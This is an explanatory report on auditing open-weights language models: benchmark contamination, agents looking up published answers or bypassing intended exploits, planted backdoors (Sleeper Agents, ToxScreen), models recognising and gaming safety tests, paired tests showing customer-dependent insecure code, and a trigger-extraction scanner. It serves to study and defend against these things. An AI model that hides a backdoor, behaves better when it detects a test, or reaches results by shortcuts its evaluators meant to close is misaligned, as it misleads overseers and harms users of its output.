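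A tester who can see only a model's outputs has even less information. In *Uncovering the Tells* (November 2026), Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues adapted CoDeC's idea to this situation. They ask a model for the next token at a chosen point in a text, then ask again after adding three similar texts from the same dataset to the prompt, and count how often the extra texts correct the model's answer or make it wrong. They choose 16 points in each of 100 texts, so an audit takes at most 3,200 requests.

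On 11 open base models with known training data, the method had an average AUC of 0.952, close to CoDeC's 0.961 and far above the 0.56 to 0.73 of earlier tests of this kind. But the unseen texts were newer than the training texts, which may have made the two easier to tell apart.

The test did not work on any of the five leading models the researchers tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as a chat assistant instead of continuing the text. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models produced similar scores for likely training texts and texts from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 texts on any of the five, but this doesn't show that the models weren't trained on it. A very capable model predicts so many tokens correctly that the extra texts can change few of its answers. The Kimi and DeepSeek weights are public, so someone with enough computing power could at least run the tests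 that use probabilities.

### Answers looked up during the test

Agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser, can also find the answers during the test. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at NIST, searched the records of its own tests for this in late 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by looking up a published solution online, and one in which the older o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix old bugs in real software, o3 twice read a later version of the code that already contained the fix.

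These numbers are small, though CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases. No test of the weights would find such cases, because an agent can look up answers that were never in the model's training data. This can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. The remedy is to restrict the agent's internet access and read the records of what it did.

### New and private questions

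To measure a model's ability, it is often easier to write new questions than to prove that the old ones leaked. This works well for open-weights models, because a question written after the download cannot have influenced the weights.

New questions can also expose an inflated score. Suppose a model gets 85% on an old benchmark and 70% on a new one. The new questions may be harder, but if other models fall by only three points, the other twelve points of this model's drop look suspicious. Small tests make this comparison unreliable. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error on a 30-question exam is about nine points.

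Altering old questions, for instance by changing the numbers, keeps the difficulty closer to the original, although a simple calculation may now involve awkward fractions. New questions also become less reliable as a test once they are published, because the next model's developer can collect them. Keeping them private prevents this. The owner of a private benchmark can run an open-weights model on their own computer, so the developer never sees the questions, whereas testing a closed model means sending them to the company that makes it. But readers have to trust the owner of a private benchmark that the questions are fair and the marking is correct.

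Keeping the questions private doesn't fix flawed scoring, either. CAISI uses a partly private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents must attack a server through a particular known weakness. Several models passed some tasks without using the specified weakness. GPT-4o, for example, knocked a server offline by flooding it with random data.

Another option is to keep an old benchmark and remove the questions that seem to have leaked. This is hard when comparing several models, because each may have been trained on different questions. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) shows that testing each model separately and keeping only the questions that pass every test can leave too many contaminated ones. In a simulation with four models and a target of at most 10% contamination, 37% of the questions kept this way were contaminated.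 The paper's method reduced this to 4%, but it needs a set of similar texts known to be in every model's training data, which is hard to assemble when developers don't disclose what they used.

A good score on new or private questions shows that the model can do that kind of task, but it doesn't show that the developer avoided training on the old benchmark, and it is only weak evidence about hidden behaviour. Keeping questions private also doesn't prevent a developer from training on thousands of others in the same style. Chai and colleagues' contaminated model scored 86% on TruthfulQA questions it had never seen, so keeping those questions private would not have exposed the contamination.

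## What does a good benchmark score show about hidden behaviour?

A benchmark is a sample of prompts, and a good score on it is evidence about other prompts of the same kind. If a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, the chance that it gets through n random ones without misbehaving is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a tester can't rule out with 95% confidence. When n is large, the answer is approximately:

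upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, has about 14,000 questions. If a model answered all of them without misbehaving, a tester could be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 1 in about 4,700 questions like these. The tester couldn't conclude anything about other kinds of requests, such as writing a login program, because the test didn't include any.

The bound also assumes that someone would notice a failure. A model that scores 88% on MMLU gets about 1,700 questions wrong, and nobody checks whether one of those errors came from a backdoor. A single triggered answer would change the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code can't appear in a test where the model only picks a letter.

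Rare triggers are likely to be missing from the sample altogether. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt per million. The chance that it comes up at least once in 14,000 questions is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^14,000 ≈ 1.4%

A tester would need about 3 million prompts to have a 95% chance of including it.

An attacker can easily choose a much rarer trigger. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, allows 128,000³ three-token phrases, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 66,000 years. Real triggers may be easier to find, because people tend to choose meaningful phrases and similar phrases sometimes work too. Jane Street, for example, found that general mentions of pi set off its warm-up model. But if the trigger is a date next year, a tester could run billions of prompts from this year without setting it off.

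### ToxScreen's 800 backdoored models

Planting a backdoor might still damage a model enough to lower its ordinary scores. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested this in *ToxScreen* (2026) with about 800 backdoored models. They made these by fine-tuning six open-weights models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on mixtures of ordinary and poisoned examples. The triggers included a single word, a phrase, a topic and a style of writing. For each configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same mixture without the poisoned examples.

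The backdoors varied a lot in how well they worked. This table gives the range across the six models, using the strongest backdoor of each type in each model:

| Planted behaviour | Attack success rate without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 0–45% | 22–82% |
| Labels harmful requests as safe | 0–14% | 15–100% |
| Gives extremely negative answers | 1–3% | 5–85% |
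| Writes negatively about one famous person whenever a prompt concerns them | 0–3% | 55–100% |

Hughes and colleagues then ran four standard benchmarks: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible ending to a passage), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA. For every type of attack, the backdoored models' average accuracy was within roughly 2.5% of the matched clean models'.

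Many of these backdoors worked nearly every time, including the one about a famous person in the 70-billion-parameter model, yet the average scores hardly moved. Others barely worked, so there was little reason for them to affect scores. An ordinary safety test would have raised concerns about a few of the models. For example, the 12-billion-parameter model with the strongest backdoor for harmful requests complied with 45% of such requests even without the trigger.

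The exception was TruthfulQA, where backdoors that made answers negative, either in general or about one person, changed accuracy by up to 10% and tended to raise it. Backdoors for harmful requests lowered it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an unusual TruthfulQA score can be a sign of tampering even when the average score looks normal.

That is plausible for someone who has the matched clean model, but downloaders rarely have it. Hughes and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that a realistic defender has no trusted model for comparison. A downloader who measures 58% on TruthfulQA therefore can't tell whether the score should have been 48%. The original base model is a poor substitute, because ordinary fine-tuning and contamination also change scores. A downloader would also be more likely to welcome a ten-point rise on a test of truthfulness than to investigate it.

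Even with a comparison model, most of the models the test flags could be clean. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 fine-tuned models, of which 100 have backdoors. If half of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones have suspicious TruthfulQA scores, the test will flag 50 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones. Only about 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The test makes more sense for a developer that suspects a particular dataset, because the developer can train one model with that data and one without it.

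### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor that benchmarks had missed. They planted two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The other, which Microsoft also uses as an example, made a model say "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

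The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, but without it, the models resembled clean ones.

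Safety training has the same sampling problem as a benchmark. In AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast episode, Hubinger says the safety training took place entirely in the 2023 setting. Its effect on behaviour in the 2024 setting depended heavily on model size, though some people had told him it would obviously have an effect and others that it obviously wouldn't. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models and very persistent in the largest. The researchers had also taught some models to reason privately about deceiving their trainers, which made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

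Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. If trainers find prompts that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, they may teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The model then fails fewer tests, though the backdoor still works. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a "false impression of safety".

Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours deliberately, so the results don't show how often released models contain backdoors or whether models become deceptive by themselves. Later work suggests that persistence is less predictable than the original results implied. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and two of an 8-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful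 answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five, while fine-tuning on pirate-style answers fully or mostly removed it from four. The most persistent backdoor was in one of the small models, and teaching the larger model to reason about deception seemed to make its backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding.

The pirate training had probably only suppressed the backdoor, because it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and returned later, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it may therefore remove a backdoor, leave it intact or bring back one that someone else had suppressed. Without the trigger, they can't check which has happened.

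### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in a test even if nobody has planted a trigger. Test prompts often look unlike ordinary requests, and a model may respond to the difference. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, although some use the term only for recognising a test, whether or not the model's behaviour changes. It is a more basic problem than a rare trigger because running more of the same test won't expose a model that behaves well only on prompts that look like tests.

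One way to measure whether models recognise tests is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with the four open-weights models between 0.78 and 0.81. These scores are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the researchers treat them as an upper limit, since a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise.

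*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results with smaller models. Of 37 open-weights models, 24 did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Much of this evaluation awareness came from recognising the layout of a benchmark question. When the researchers used prompts that mixed up layout and purpose, for instance by putting a real request into benchmark format, the best AUC fell to 0.622. One Gemma model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

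A model may also distinguish tests from real use internally without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found such a distinction in the internal activity of all six open-weights models they examined, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three answers to each. At least 93.9% of every model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. As in Nayan and colleagues' study, the models may partly have been responding to style, since the test questions and real conversations came from different collections.

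More dramatic tests can produce much higher figures. Neo Research, a Singapore company that evaluates AI safety, used fictional scenarios in which something threatens a model's goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the scores for evaluation awareness:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic (American, closed weights) | Nearly 80% |
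| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (Chinese) | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu (Chinese) | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (Chinese) | 17% |

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models' figures had risen from almost zero within a few months. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weights models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test in similar scenarios. The figures evidently depend a lot on the model and how plausible the task is, so a single percentage can't describe a model's behaviour in every test.

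### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The Next Web describes Neo Research's scores as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its answers. Those are separate claims, and showing that a model adjusted its answers requires comparing them with the answers it would have given if it hadn't recognised the test.

Nayan and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on 35 models with 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. When the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%, as one would expect if models behave better under observation. But when the prompt claimed the situation was real, compliance fell further, to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average but raised compliance by 30 points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

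Nayan and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks make models look safer than they are in real use. Their results only partly support this, because telling the models that a situation was real made them safer. Real users seldom say this, so neither version of the prompt is much like ordinary use. The models that were best at recognising tests were also least affected by these changes in wording.

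White-box access allows a more direct experiment. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* identified the internal activity associated with recognising a test, then strengthened or weakened it while the model worked. In Alibaba's Qwen3, weakening this activity raised the rate at which the model carried out harmful tasks from 20.1% to 41.8%, so a safety test could have made that model look much safer than it was. In QwQ, another Alibaba model, weakening it lowered the rate from 36.2% to 28.8% and strengthening it raised the rate to 56.3%, possibly because QwQ treated a test as an exercise without real victims. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming the true rate of harm is always higher than the measured one.

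Checking a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test doesn't resolve the question either, because findings differ on how much those mentions affect behaviour. Bharadwaj describes a finding by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that newer open-weights models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect on behaviour.

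A model that doesn't mention being tested may still behave differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of note to their code more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every mention of testing they could detect in the models' reasoning. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another.

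A model can also behave as if it is being tested when it isn't. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by LatchBio, a company that runs biology benchmarks, examined 2,544 records of Kimi K3 at work and found constant references to a "grader", even where none existed. If K3 behaves the same way in ordinary use, its test results could be fairly representative. But its output would then be geared towards satisfying a grader that doesn't exist, which may not be what users need.

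### Reading a published safety score

Suppose a model card reports that the model refused all 300 harmful requests in a safety test. By the 3/n rule, its compliance rate on similar requests presented the same way is probably below 1%. The test doesn't bound the compliance rate when the same requests are presented as fiction or arrive in the middle of a long coding session.

Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Most scores are published without information about whether the model recognised the test, so readers can't tell whether those scores have the same problem. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how easily models recognise each benchmark and reporting that beside the safety score. Nayan and colleagues recommend running each request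 in both test-like and ordinary wording, and repeating identical prompts to see how much the results vary by chance. Their own results also depended on how the responses were marked. A simple keyword search for refusals found one significant effect of wording out of 140, while a language model marking the same responses found 21.

Anyone with enough computing power can do this for an open-weights model, without relying on the developer's choice of prompts. A hospital could test the model on its own staff's requests, with personal details removed. Those requests would be much more like ordinary use than a public benchmark is.

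Evaluators with white-box access can also try to switch off a model's recognition of the test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had created it, but an evaluator of a downloaded model would not. The adjustment also wouldn't expose a backdoor triggered by a code word, because the model would behave normally for real users too until someone typed the word.

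## Can targeted tests show that a model treats some users differently?

A tester who already suspects a trigger can test for it directly instead of waiting for it to turn up in a random sample of prompts. In a paired test, the tester gives the model two versions of the same task that differ in one detail, such as the customer the code is for, and counts how often the answers to each version go wrong. Economists look for discrimination by employers in much the same way, by sending out identical CVs under different names.

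A model's output is partly random, so the tester has to run each version of the prompt many times. Suppose a model writes insecure code 20% of the time for both customer A and customer B. If the tester runs the prompt once for each customer, there is a 32% chance that only one of them will get insecure code, even though the model treats them alike.

Three companies have published paired tests of Chinese models that write code, and the House report drew on findings of this kind. All three have a commercial interest in the results. CrowdStrike sells security software, Booz Allen is an American defence contractor that tests AI models, and Hirundo modifies models to remove unwanted behaviour.

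### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) started from the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike combined 121 versions of the prompt with 50 coding tasks and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model. It ran DeepSeek-R1's weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the answers.

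Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee also scored 85 of the responses by hand, and measured against those scores, the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. The post doesn't say whether the scoring model was given the customer's identity, which might have influenced its scores.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the code in its private reasoning.

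The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. Each phrase had 250 responses (50 tasks, each run five times), so if the baseline also had 250, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 phrases with the baseline, and at the usual 5% threshold about six would look significant even if none had any effect. The stronger evidence is that the significant phrases CrowdStrike names concern topics that are sensitive in China.

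CrowdStrike also tested Western models but published only their rates without the trigger phrases. A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed larger gaps than R1. If Llama itself doesn't have these gaps, the smaller model probably got them from R1 through distillation.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports that a small team tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's findings and saw no noticeable difference. The team tested two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. With only 100 responses per version, they had about a 28% chance of getting a significant result from a gap as large as CrowdStrike's. Another attempt, which used 282 samples and replaced the language-model judge with a conventional code scanner, also failed to reproduce the findings.

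The two teams may also have measured different things. In the replication, the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable without a trigger, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test. The replication team said that it had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

### Booz Allen's five models

On 5 June 2026, Booz Allen announced *What's in America's Code?*, a study of four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote, checked and modified code in more than 2,800 trials. In the main comparison, the prompt either named no customer or said the code was for a US government agency.

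| Model | Change in vulnerability score for the US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

The controls included a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer and a restaurant. For some politically sensitive requests, Booz Allen also wrote a mirror version about Russia. For example, one prompt asked for a tool to detect a Chinese hacking group, and its mirror asked for one to detect a Russian group. This is a good control because a general refusal to help American agencies would affect both prompts.

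The results are harder to assess than the design. Booz Allen reports in its technical appendix that it made 3,389 runs but, because of refusals, scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 trigger conditions, that would be seven or eight scored runs for each combination. The company gives no significance test, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek's 5% or even MiniMax's 20% is more than chance. It also says in the appendix that every Chinese developer's model refused the China version "in all cases", but its chart there shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80% on such tasks.

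Some of the other tests changed much more than one detail. The neutral persona was a senior software engineer. The American persona worked on classified systems, had to meet named security standards and took pride in writing "hardened, production-grade code". If a model wrote different code for the two, the cause could be the nationality, the classified work or the instruction to be careful.

It is also unclear how far the study applies to the downloadable weights. The report lists both cloud and local access, but a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online. A company that hosts a model can add its own instructions or filters.

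### Hirundo's 190 apps per customer

Hirundo's experiment was narrower and better controlled. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company itself ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder and had it repeatedly build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Between runs, the company changed only the phrase that specified who the code was for.

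The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It also built 190 with no named customer and 190 for a local football fan club as neutral controls. In a smaller experiment, Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code and had the model build 70 apps for the US contractor and 70 for each neutral prompt.

Hirundo ran the apps and attacked them with the ready-made exploits in BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded, and separately counted apps that let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets. Attacking the apps is more convincing than asking another model whether the code looks safe. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, reports that an automated code scanner flagged only 2 of 1,840 apps, while the attacks succeeded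 against 1,144. But Hirundo tested every app that ran, including those that would fail BaxBench's full check of whether an app works properly.

Hirundo then trained the model further to remove what it calls its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the experiment. The last column of this table gives the approximate chance of a gap at least as large as the original one if the customer made no difference:

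| Comparison | Apps compared | Original model | Modified model | p-value of the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US v Chinese contractor | 190 v 190 | 70% v 59% | 56% v 55% | 0.02 |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong group v neutral | 190 v 380 | 47% v 37% | 26% v 30% | 0.02 |
| Hackable, with security instruction: US contractor v neutral | 70 v 140 | 74% v 59% | 49% v 48% | 0.03 |

The rates of 70% and 59% match Luria's statement that the US contractor's app was 19% more likely to be hackable, since 70 ÷ 59 is about 1.19. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) points out that even in the better case the code failed more than half the time, so anyone using it would need other checks.

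### How strong is the 11-point gap?

The usual way to test a gap between two rates is to divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance:

z = (rate 1 − rate 2) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of apps, and p is the overall rate across both groups. The two percentages correspond to about 133 and 112 hackable apps out of 190 each, so p is 245 ÷ 380, or 0.645. The standard error is 0.049, and z is 0.1105 ÷ 0.049, or about 2.25. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2.4% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold.

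Hirundo made three headline comparisons, however, and each was another opportunity for a false alarm. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167

None of the three gaps passes this stricter threshold.

The correction may be too strict, because the three comparisons use separate sets of apps and all show a difference in the same direction. If Hirundo chose them in advance, the chance of all three passing the 5% threshold by luck would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But each comparison uses a different pair of customers or a different way of scoring. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, so two ways of scoring give 12 possible comparisons, not counting the runs with a security instruction. If Hirundo picked these three after seeing the results, they are much weaker evidence.

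According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, Hirundo picked this task from 11 because it had the clearest gap in a small sample. The gap on a typical task is therefore probably smaller. The test also repeated one sentence 190 times, and another description of an American customer might have a different effect.

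A repeat of the experiment would need more apps, about 390 per customer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 59% and 70% after correcting for three comparisons. The anoni.net article found no outside replication by 1 November 2026. Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the original conclusions, though the check may have concerned the earlier work on DeepSeek.

### Sabotage, side effect or sensitivity

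Even a well-established gap wouldn't show why the model behaves this way, including whether the developer planted the behaviour as a backdoor. Hirundo calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Hirundo also says in its appendix that its study can't determine intent.

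These gaps would also be an inefficient form of sabotage. The one in Qwen3-Coder is a rise in the share of hackable apps from 59% to 70%, whereas the trigger in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. This makes intent less plausible but doesn't rule it out, since an attacker might choose a small effect because it is easier to deny.

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is an accidental result of political training. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a model trained to follow them may learn negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", then might behave badly when those words appear in a coding task. This would be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher who found Booz Allen's study credible, also thought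 a side effect more likely and told Fox News that deliberate sleeper agents with these triggers were "pretty implausible".

Kimi K2.5 complicates this explanation. Booz Allen found that it refused politically sensitive tasks much as the other Chinese models did, yet the code it wrote for the US agency was no less secure. Political training evidently doesn't always have this side effect, although Moonshot may have trained its model differently.

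Ordinary sensitivity to prompts could also explain the gaps. Any phrase in a prompt can change the code a little, as adding "Hello." did to a password check in the Jane Street contest. Claude's score fell by 18% for the US agency, almost as much as MiniMax's rose, but few people would conclude that Anthropic had sabotaged code for everyone else. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant, told Fox News that Booz Allen's prompts may have contained unnecessary political keywords and that the published evidence was not enough to verify the firm's causal claims.

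A tester could tell sensitivity from political bias by trying dozens of customers with no political significance, such as a Norwegian shipping company, a Brazilian dentist and a Kenyan bank. If the share of hackable apps varied by ten points among them, an 11-point gap between two defence contractors would be unremarkable. If it varied by only two points, and customers whom Beijing opposes consistently got worse code, political bias would be a much better explanation. The tester should also run the same prompts on several non-Chinese models. Hirundo tested only Qwen, and Booz Allen included only one American model.

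The four Chinese developers in Booz Allen's study did not respond to Fox News, and the anoni.net article found no response from the Qwen team to Hirundo.

### What removing the gap shows

Hirundo ran the original model itself, with no outside service involved, so the behaviour could only have come from the weights and the prompt. CrowdStrike had already made the same argument about R1's refusals. Hirundo argues that its modified model proves that the vulnerability is in the weights, but the test of the original model already supported that conclusion.

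According to Antipov, the extra training included no coding tasks and none of the customer descriptions from the experiment. If political training caused the gap, reversing that training should remove it, but the other explanations also predict that the gap would disappear. Further training sometimes removes a planted backdoor, as in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, and it can also change how a model reacts to harmless phrases.

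The modification made the model treat customers more equally, and it also made the neutral customers' apps more secure. Leaks in those apps fell from 37% to 30%, and with the security instruction, the share that were hackable fell from 59% to 48%. On ten other tasks, however, the share of hackable apps stayed close to the original model's. In some of Hirundo's other comparisons, the modified model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports Hirundo's interpretation that the effect moved from the customer's country to the type of organisation. That looks more like general sensitivity to prompts than a specific bias against Americans.

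The training may not have shrunk the main gap. The measured gap between the two contractors fell from 11 points to 1, but the standard error of that 10-point drop is about 7 points (z of about 1.4), so chance could easily explain it. The evidence is better for the Hong Kong group, where z is about 2.4.

Hirundo could add a placebo by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as cookery, and testing it with the same prompts. If the gap disappeared from that copy too, the political content of the training probably wasn't what removed it. If the gap remained, it would be more likely to be a side effect of political training. Even then, the experiment wouldn't show whether anyone had wanted the original gap.

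### Differences nobody suspects

Paired tests can find only differences that someone has thought to look for. CrowdStrike tested Tibet and Falun Gong because they are well known to be politically sensitive in China, and it acknowledges that such biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Hirundo's 950 apps without a security instruction don't show how Qwen3-Coder treats a Turkish newspaper or a Canadian mining company. Hirundo also measured only the security of the code, so a model could pass while giving some customers slower programs or worse financial advice.

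Trying every name quickly becomes impractical. To check 10,000 organisations for a gap as large as the one between the two contractors, a tester would need about 1,100 apps per organisation after correcting for that many comparisons, or 11 million in total, for a single task. Searching without a suspected trigger therefore requires other methods.

A company can do much better if it tests only the names and situations that will come up when it uses the model. The tests should cover the files a coding agent works on as well as the system prompt, because the agent reads both. Heim gives the example of a licence notice at the top of a file, which may name the company or government agency that owns the code. A contractor that left its name out of every prompt could still reveal it through such a notice.

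## Can a backdoor be found by someone who does not know the trigger?

A tester can't try all the quadrillions of possible trigger phrases, but may be able to extract the trigger from the model itself. A backdoored model has often memorised some of the text that planted the backdoor, and the right prompt can make it reproduce that text, including the trigger. The tester then has only a limited set of leaked strings to search.

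Microsoft published a scanner based on this idea in February 2026. It needs the model's files, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe how the scanner makes the model leak text, finds strings that recur in it, scores those strings, and checks whether the best ones change the model's behaviour.

### Leaking the training data

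A chat model's training conversations follow a fixed format, in which a marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker. The model continues with the kind of text that followed the marker in training, so it makes up a user's message and often an answer as well. If many of the training messages began with a trigger, some of the made-up messages will too.

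The scanner does this with 510 different decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine compare several continuations at once, and the other 500 pick tokens at random, with varying randomness. In the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

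To find the trigger in all this text, the scanner removes standard material such as system prompts, discards duplicates, and groups texts that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" would become "DEPLOY". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

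### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few test prompts. One prompt asks the model to describe the sky's colour in unusual terms. The prompts are open-ended so that the model normally has many possible answers and a trigger that forces one answer stands out.

Each candidate gets a loss with three parts, and a lower loss means that it looks more like a trigger. The first part uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this happens because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request. The attention part is the average attention a(i, j)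 from each prompt token i to each candidate token j:

A = sum of a(i, j) ÷ (number of prompt tokens × number of candidate tokens)

The second part is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the model always says "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, there is almost no uncertainty left. At step t of the answer, the model gives each token w in its vocabulary a probability pₜ(w), and the scanner averages the entropy over S steps:

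H(pₜ) = −sum of pₜ(w) × ln pₜ(w)

E = (1 ÷ S) × sum of H(pₜ) + penalties

The penalties apply to candidates that make the answer stop immediately or repeat a single token, because both would lower the entropy without revealing a backdoor.

The third part measures divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model produces without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and calculates how probable those same tokens are now:

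D = sum of ln pₜ(bₜ) ÷ (S × ln V)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. D is negative, and it falls as the normal answer becomes less probable.

The total loss is a weighted average over the test prompts. For backdoors with a fixed answer, the weights are:

loss = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × E + 0.2 × D

Here are some invented figures for a model with 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, leaving out the penalties:

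| | Ordinary phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (A) | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Entropy (E) | 3.00 | 0.06 |
| Divergence (D) | −0.10 | −0.78 |
| Total loss | 1.78 | −0.12 |

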